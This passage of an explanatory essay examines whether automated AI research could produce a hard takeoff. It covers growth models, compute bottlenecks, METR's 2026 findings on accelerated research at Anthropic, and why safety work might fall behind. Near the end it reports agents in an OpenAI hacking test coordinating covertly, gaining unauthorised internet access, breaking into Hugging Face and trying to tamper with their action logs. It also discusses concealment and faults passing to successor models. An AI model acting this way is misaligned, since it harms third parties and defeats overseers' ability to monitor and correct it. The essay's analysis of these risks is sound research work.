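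Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the cycles to add up to a finite time and the gains from all the cycles to add up to infinity. If the cycles take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their total length still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every cycle brings an enormous gain. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and adding the same small amount in each cycle is enough for a singularity.

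The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose that computer speeds double in two years, and that AI systems then do the research that produces faster computers. The new computers run these AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

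Now assume that no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, but every later doubling also takes 3 months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. After that, their speed increases 16-fold every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but much faster than the doubling every two years that the example began with.

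A minimum cycle length rules out a singularity, but growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If every cycle takes three months and squares the software's efficiency, efficiency rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but efficiency remains finite on every date. In the continuous equation, any q above 1 leads to a singularity, but Ord finds that once the model includes the length of the cycles, growth faster than exponential normally happens without one.

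Ord thinks there is very likely a lower limit on generation time. Some improvements take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) within seconds. But he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

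He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. AI first shortens the research cycle, so the growth rate climbs from its human level towards a much higher one. When the cycle can't get much shorter, growth continues at that high rate, then levels off as the software approaches a ceiling. A hard takeoff could happen during the early phases without anything becoming infinite.

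The limit still matters in practice, because a hard takeoff lasting eight months has room for only two complete three-month cycles. For software to become a thousand times as efficient in that time, each cycle would have to make it about 32 times as efficient, or the cycles would have to get shorter.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, which takes compute as well as labour. Beyond some point, adding AI researchers might not help without more compute for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

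Davidson and Houlden include a mild version of this bottleneck in their model, where labour is only a share, α (alpha), of the input to research and compute for experiments is the rest. The returns to research, r, become λα/β. With α at 0.5, λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 0.6 instead of 1.2. If the first doubling still takes one month, ten doublings take about 20 months instead of 7.5. Their central value for β is lower, at 0.25, which brings r back to 1.2.

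Their formula is mild because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. In a harsher model, some questions can be answered only with an experiment of a certain size, and no number of extra researchers could answer them sooner.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think AI researchers could work around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, remove errors before running them, and stop each one as soon as it produced a clear result. They could also work more on scaffolding and other improvements that need little compute.

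The historical record can't show whether AI progress would continue at the same pace with a fixed supply of compute, because compute and the number of researchers grew at the same time. Some of the progress that people attribute to researchers may have come from added compute. Eth and Davidson also concede that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, and fixed hardware would end that. But Davidson and Houlden argue that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest models of their time. Because those models have grown along with compute, developers can't run many more such experiments now than they could before. If progress has continued anyway, a fixed supply of compute may be less of a handicap than it seems.

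In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers thought they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that compute matters, but that many other things do too. However, this is only their impression, and they have never worked alongside millions of AI colleagues. The workarounds make it unlikely that progress would stop, but they could easily be too weak to keep r above 1.

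### Training time

Training a leading model takes about three months. If every improvement required training a new model, progress could not keep accelerating for long.

Developers can make some improvements without training a new model from scratch, such as by improving scaffolding or giving an existing model a short round of extra training. They can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Eth and Davidson give the example of a developer who splits a 30-fold gain, completing the next run in a third of the time and using the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model.

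Davidson and Houlden tested how much the need for faster training would slow progress. They required training to become twice as fast whenever software progress became twice as fast, and assumed that this would take one additional doubling of software efficiency. In the example with β at 0.5, the pace of progress would then double after every eleven doublings of efficiency instead of every ten. The first ten doublings would take about 7.7 months instead of 7.5. The results of their full simulations also changed very little.

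This assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs. Eth and Davidson say that runs could eventually approach zero length, whereas Ord expects a limit to how short they can get. His objection rules out a singularity, but a takeoff lasting months would require much less shortening. For example, cutting training from three months to two weeks would raise the number of generations possible in eight months from two to 17. It is unclear whether developers could do that and still make each new system much better than the last.

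### The ceiling on software

Software can't improve forever on the same computers. As Davidson and Houlden put it, a basic calculator will never match a top human expert, however good its program is.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement by starting from human learning. A person's brain may perform roughly 10^24 calculations in 30 years of life. If training the first AI that can fully automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations, it will be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. In case these figures are wrong, they allow for a gap of anywhere from a hundred to a million times. They also think AI could learn far more efficiently than people do, because it could study better material for the equivalent of thousands of years, and its design wouldn't have to fit inside a skull or arise through evolution.

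In total, they put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first such AI. They say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, and they acknowledge that such gains would be much larger than any researchers have measured. Their best historical example is an improvement of two orders of magnitude in three years.

A distant ceiling can still affect progress early on. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, progress would stop accelerating after about a 70-fold gain. It would then slow down, though from a much higher speed. They assume that r falls steadily because this makes the model easy to use, and they say the assumption could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

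An intelligence explosion could also end far below any theoretical limit. Ord suggests that it might reach the limits of neural networks or silicon chips, or run out of useful training data. It could even stall because of a weakness in the system that started it. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at quite different levels of ability.

### Three feedback loops

The discussion so far has assumed a constant amount of compute, but AI could also help produce more of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them, work now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run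 more chip factories, and do the mining and transport that the factories depend on.

They measure the possible gains in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Their estimates, which they describe as very rough, are:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
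| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to update factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

The loop in which robots build more robots and factories is the slowest, but it is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, unless raw materials become scarce. If the robots also get better at the work, output more than doubles. Doubling the effort put into software research may not double its output, because new ideas get harder to find. But the software loop is much faster and needs no construction, so it has the best chance of causing a sudden takeoff.

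AI would probably automate AI research before chip research and production. AI companies can study their own researchers' work and generate the data they need to automate it. Chip research happens largely at other companies, where experienced staff pass much of the knowledge on to newer staff and researchers have to test ideas in the physical world. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

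Even if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, the software loop would have a head start. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making enough new chips to match the world's existing stock of AI chips would take about a year. By then, AI software might have advanced several generations.

The loops can also build on each other. Better chips make new kinds of software possible, and better software speeds up chip research. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if the software and chip technology loops work together, and about 90% with all three. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human causes of delay. (Which loop does most of the work also affects who gains power, since chip production involves many more companies and countries than software does.)

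They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In a gradual scenario, progress speeds up only as robots expand the industry, because the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate it. In a bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops drive progress later. In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make and improve chips much faster, so progress hardly pauses.

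Only the rapid scenario is clearly a hard takeoff. In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become significantly superhuman only after long delays and industrial growth. A weak software loop would therefore make a hard takeoff less likely, but an intelligence explosion could still come later and more slowly through hardware.

Davidson and colleagues think a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, lasting minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely now. Training a new AI model takes about three months, compute is limited, and even a model of takeoff with very aggressive assumptions produces a takeoff that lasts months. But they think progress could become extremely fast later in an intelligence explosion, with effective compute conceivably doubling every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. As evidence that physical things can multiply this quickly, they note that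 a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double in days.

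## Whether a hard takeoff is achievable

For decades, AI did little of the work of AI research, so arguments about whether a hard takeoff was achievable relied on analogies and on models with uncertain inputs. In November 2026, METR published an outside study concluding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI systems). The older arguments still matter, because a doubled pace is far from a hard takeoff.

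### The argument for gradual progress

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* starts from the fact that most inventions have worse predecessors. Before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. It will already be valuable, so companies will use and sell it, and both research and the economy will speed up. When the superb version arrives, it will be a modest improvement on systems that have already changed the world. Competition makes this more likely, since many firms will be looking for any weaker version that could earn a lot of money.

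Yudkowsky replied that some processes have thresholds, and that a version just below the threshold may be worth almost nothing. His main example is human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but chimpanzees have not built any civilisation. He has also used the first nuclear reactor as an example. As long as each splitting atom set off slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction died out. When the operators pulled the control rod out a little further, the average rose just above one and the reaction kept growing.

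Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology. AI companies deliberately work on whatever is useful, so they are less likely to leave a large, easy gain untouched for long.

Events so far support Christiano's view that AGI would have useful predecessors. OpenAI was already earning billions of dollars a year in 2025, before any company had AGI by the definition used here. But useful predecessors don't rule out a threshold, and the growth equation has one where the returns to research equal 1. AI could take over research smoothly, earning money throughout, and then go from AGI to superintelligence in eight months.

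Christiano himself now thinks this could happen very soon. He leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave his views as a private citizen. In a November 2026 interview, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers would produce AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. Humans would then have "very little chance of competing with them or controlling them", as thezvi quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. According to the interviewer, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

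Christiano had earlier also given a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, but that figure was for the economy doubling in one year without first doubling in four years, while the new one is about a date. His timeline has clearly changed, but he could still expect each AI system to be only slightly better than the last. thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

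### What the models estimate

Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast a takeoff driven by software alone might be. Their model has three main inputs: how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over all AI research, the returns to research (r), and the distance to the ceiling on software. Using a range of values for each input, they found a roughly 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress within one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

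Whether either outcome would be a hard takeoff depends on the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Under the model, a takeoff of less than a year is more likely than not if the gap is about three years of progress at the ordinary pace, but the chance falls to about one in five if the gap is ten years. Nobody knows how large the gap is, and the model can't be used to estimate it because it measures gains in efficiency. The probabilities also assume that AI can already do all AI research, so they don't indicate when that will happen.

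Critics object that such estimates rest on weak inputs, and Davidson and Houlden concede much of this. Their range for the ceiling is partly a guess, and their central value for r is close enough to 1 that a modest error would turn acceleration into slowdown. The model also applies a figure estimated from human research to millions of AI workers on a fixed supply of compute.

The 60% is therefore best read as a summary of the authors' beliefs about the inputs. Someone who thinks experiments limit research more severely could put lower values into the same equations and get a much lower figure. The model is more useful for showing that a year of very fast progress doesn't require extreme assumptions. Such progress would need AI that can do the research, a large initial speed-up, and returns that don't fall too quickly.

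### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary of the study, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff, and the company gave them test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, the efficiency of its algorithms, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

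The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores would rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

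Unreleased models account for part of this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three that finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that without them, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the Claude Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. Outsiders face the same problem in *AI 2027*, where the public can't see the systems that would reveal a change of pace.

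The figure also depends on the calculation method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR therefore gave a broader judgement alongside the measurement. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks where it is clear what counts as success. METR was less sure about broader and vaguer work.

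METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated what new models can do in practice.

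### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A faster pace is evidence for recursive self-improvement only if AI is behind it. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long.

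Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought both a one-off jump and a rate of improvement about two to three times that of other models. A new technique can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic without necessarily leading to further acceleration.

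Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration in AI progress. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration either.

The evidence behind the 80% figure is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

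Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

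Anthropic's own public account had been more cautious than METR's, although the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and so may have had a reason to welcome a report of rapid progress. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research.

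Humans were still directing the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic had therefore not reached full automation, the point at which, in the growth equation, more efficient software automatically means more researchers. Its pace still depended partly on how quickly people could decide what to try and check the results.

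### Why doubling the pace takes so much labour

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates that algorithms improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up AI caused.

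Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times as much effective labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the same pace takes more and more labour. Her final guess is an uplift of about tenfold. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than giving each one nine colleagues.

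Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this is twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The similarity to Cotra's figure is encouraging but weak evidence, because the numbers came from informal polls and interviews. AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in METR's earlier randomised trial, which is a good reason to measure such gains instead of asking about them.

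Code output is another source of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated what this implies for research as a whole, and in every model he tried, coding agents alone gave an uplift of more than twofold. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true of AI-written code. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

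The table extends Cotra's reasoning to faster rates of progress. It assumes that half of ordinary progress comes from training compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate, and that labour and experiments matter equally. It leaves out the extra labour needed as easy ideas run out.

| Overall pace, compared with the past | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
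| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

On these assumptions, moving from a doubled pace to a tenfold one requires about 40 times as much additional uplift. People who still direct and check every project probably couldn't use that much help. AI that replaced the researchers might supply it, as in Davidson and Houlden's example of a 900-fold gain in labour. METR's finding about autonomy is therefore very important to whether a hard takeoff is achievable, because AI assistance may be enough to double the pace, but a tenfold pace probably requires AI to work without waiting for people.

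### Reasons the loop might be too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. METR's findings, published two months later, suggest that AI was helping more than outsiders had thought. But METR measured how much faster progress had become, while Naam's claim is about whether each gain leads to a large enough next gain, and the pace of progress could double without increasing further.

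Compute is one reason progress might stay at twice the old pace. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Also, a limit that only matters at five times the old pace wouldn't be visible at a company moving only twice as fast as before.

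Progress may also depend on the new ideas that each increase in scale makes possible. Davidson (2026) lists this among the remaining reasons for doubt in *Updates from METR report*. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so METR's study can't show how fast research would go without that growth.

Another objection is that physical experiments take time. A drug trial lasts as long as patients take to respond, and engineers have to manufacture a new chip before they can test it. No matter how intelligent an AI is, it can't learn the result before the experiment ends. If superintelligence means surpassing the best humans in medicine and engineering as well as in software, these waiting times set a minimum length for a takeoff.

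This argument is strongest for technology that nobody can simulate well. It implies that centuries of medical progress would be very hard to achieve within a few weeks. A superintelligence could shorten the wait for results by choosing better experiments and running many at once, but it couldn't eliminate the wait. The argument is much weaker for AI research, hacking, planning and persuasion, where an AI can practise on computers or learn from existing records. Patel reports Christiano's view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with it. Slow experiments may therefore do little to delay the development of superintelligence, though they may delay the technologies it builds.

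The economic evidence for a faster pace is mixed. Part of Christiano's interview is about why AI revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Unreleased models earn nothing from customers, which may explain some of the difference. Scores on well-specified tasks may also have risen faster than AI's value to paying customers.

### Forecasts after the study

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence had. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. (80% of a doubling in proportional terms is about the same, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) By this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the group had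 found that progress in 2025 was slower than in the story.

All the forecasters who contributed now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

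They used several methods to reach a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about what to research keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up from each gain in general ability keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
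| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together but not independent. Most of the methods use either METR's estimate or data from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The February date also becomes later if the model must match an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, because that estimate implies slower growth than in most of the runs. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

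The group's earlier forecasts are a reason to be cautious about its new ones. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR is right, a carefully built model was badly wrong within three months. The group suggested several possible explanations but couldn't settle on one. A model that failed to predict the speed-up may not be much better at predicting what follows, and it could err in either direction.

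Other forecasters also underestimated the pace. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi argues that people surprised by METR's result should have paid more attention to what the companies were already saying.

Well-informed people still disagree about whether a hard takeoff is likely. In a conversation published on 27 November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But both men thought the difference between their probabilities was fairly small, and even 20% is high for an event that would transform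 the world within three years.

### From a doubled pace to a hard takeoff

Davidson separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's report: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He updated strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second.

Davidson considers a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. At Anthropic, about two years' worth of ordinary progress seems to have produced a very large increase in labour, so Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he used to believe.

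He changed his mind less about how labour affects total effort. The pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, so the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra researchers barely help unless compute speeds up too, now looks wrong. He finds a more moderate view plausible, in which compute eventually caps the pace at several times its present level. METR's results don't test that view.

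The link from effort to capability also looks a little stronger, because some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably came from AI becoming easier to improve. This explanation is more plausible for people who doubt METR's 80% figure. If progress did speed up and AI labour wasn't the reason, then research effort must have been more productive than expected, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. Doubting AI's contribution therefore doesn't fully rebut the case for acceleration.

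Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way", and he seems less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year also depends on the acceleration compounding, with each speed-up bringing the next one sooner. METR has measured one doubling, and a second in less time, without faster growth in compute, would be much stronger evidence of compounding.

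Doubling the pace of progress wouldn't produce a hard takeoff by itself unless AGI and superintelligence were very close together. If they were ten years apart at the old pace, the takeoff would still last five years. To finish in eight months, progress would have to average 15 times the old pace, or 4.5 times if they were only three years apart.

A hard takeoff might therefore be possible even if compute does limit the pace of progress. If the limit were four times the present speed at Anthropic, or eight times the old pace, progress that used to take ten years would take 15 months at that limit, and progress that used to take three years would take four and a half months.

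## Why safety work and institutions could fall behind

The most common argument against a hard takeoff is about time, and it applies even if everyone involved means well. It has three premises:

1. Some of the work that protects people from dangerous AI takes calendar time, however many people or machines share it.
2. A hard takeoff leaves less calendar time for that work.
3. AI speeds up protective work less than it speeds up AI development.

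If all three are true, more of the danger arrives before anyone is ready for it. Protective work includes alignment research, testing new systems, writing laws and treaties, developing vaccines and training officials.

Some people who build AI accept a version of this argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI's abilities could grow "far beyond what society can keep up with", that people could lose control of superhuman systems, and that checks on power could erode. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research.

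All of this is uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. New technologies might also have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators, however capable the AI is.

### Work that AI can't hurry

Suppose that protecting people from some danger takes 24 months at today's human pace. AI could speed up 18 of those months, which go to tasks such as writing code, designing tests and drafting rules. AI can't shorten the other six, perhaps because a developer has to watch a system in ordinary use for half a year, or because a government has to give the public time to respond to a proposed law.

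If the two parts must happen in sequence, the 18 months of work has to fit into the time left after the fixed six months.

| Time available | Time left for the other 18 months of work | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3 times |
| 8 months | 2 months | 9 times |
| 7 months | 1 month | 18 times |
| 6 months | None | No speed-up is enough |

If AI progress doubled in pace, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, a danger that was 24 months away would be 12 months away. If only six of those months were available for safety work that would normally take 18, AI would have to triple the pace of that work. Losing another four months would leave two, and the work would have to go nine times as fast as normal.

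These figures are invented, and the result changes a lot if people can rearrange the work. If the fixed six months can run alongside everything else, an eight-month window requires a speed-up of only 2.25 times. If people instead complete four of the fixed months before the takeoff begins, six months of the window are left for the rest, so a threefold speed-up is enough.

Protection can fall behind even if AI is just as good at safety research as at any other research. Suppose that the danger and the protection against it each take 24 months to develop at the old pace. AI speeds up all the work leading to the danger, but only 18 months of the protective work, and the other 6 months take as long as before. If AI makes work three times as fast, the danger arrives after 8 months and the protection after 12. If it makes work ten times as fast, the danger arrives after 2.4 months and the protection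 after 7.8. The gap grows from 4 months to 5.4, but the AI progress made during it grows from the equivalent of 12 months at the old pace to 54.

AI development also has slow steps, such as training runs. If those also took six months and couldn't be shortened, the protection would be ready when the danger arrived. The third premise is therefore true only if protection requires more work that can't be sped up than AI development does.

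### How much safety research gets done

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared fast and slow takeoffs by how much safety research each would allow. They wrote that specific work done early might turn out to be useless because nobody knew what form advanced AI would take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would spend years with a much better idea of what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

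Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would increase the amount of research even more. Concern about AI would spread through society until safety work had at least as much support as work on climate change. The total amount of research might then be hundreds of times what researchers had done before. A small group working for many years has one advantage over a large group working briefly, because it can build on its earlier results. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the extra work to outweigh this advantage, and a slow takeoff would also leave time to build on results.

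How much the extra work would help depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, even a hard takeoff leaves enough time, and if it is close to impossible, hundreds of times more work won't be enough. A reader raised this point when Cotton-Barratt and Ord posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reply was that this point should make only a modest difference, because no existing argument about the difficulty of alignment is very robust.

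A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose that solving alignment could take anywhere from one unit of work to a million, and that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. The chance of solving it in time would then be one third if the takeoff allows 100 units of work, and two thirds if it allows 10,000. Someone this unsure about the difficulty should therefore care a great deal about a hundredfold increase in research.

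Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence its speed, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. Extra work makes more difference in a fast takeoff because so little other work will get done. They also considered AI modelled closely on the brain. It would be hard to understand, which is bad in a fast takeoff, but for the same reason it might be worse at improving itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested that, on balance, people should perhaps prefer this kind of AI.

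Some of the expected benefits of a slow takeoff have arrived before AGI. Researchers can now study systems that write most of the code at the companies that build them, and concern about AI has reached heads of government. A hard takeoff that began in 2027 would therefore follow years of warning and research. But if AI researchers invented new kinds of AI during the takeoff, the earlier safety work might apply to designs that nobody used any more.

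### Learning from weaker systems

People learn about dangerous behaviour partly by seeing it in systems too weak to do catastrophic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation in August.

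Ord argues that recursive self-improvement could remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power, because each new model would be a larger jump. If research goes ten times as fast and a developer still completes a new model every three months, each model is thirty months of ordinary progress ahead of the last. A fault that would have first appeared in mild form in an intermediate model would instead first appear in a much more capable one.

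If the developer kept the jumps small by completing ten models in those three months, each would be the newest for only about nine days, less time than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack took. Faster progress therefore means either larger jumps or less time to study each system.

Weaker systems are useful for this purpose only if they fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Researchers may learn little about a system that can hide its aims by studying one that can't. The agents' attempts to alter their own records suggest that concealment begins early enough for researchers to study it, though a more capable system might conceal its actions very differently.

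Developers may already have more warnings than they can study. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm. More time between models would let people work through these incidents, but so would more investigators.

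### Faults that pass to successors

A misaligned AI that helps build the next AI could pass on its faults. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes how this could become a "misalignment cycle". Apollo studies AI systems that deceive their developers.

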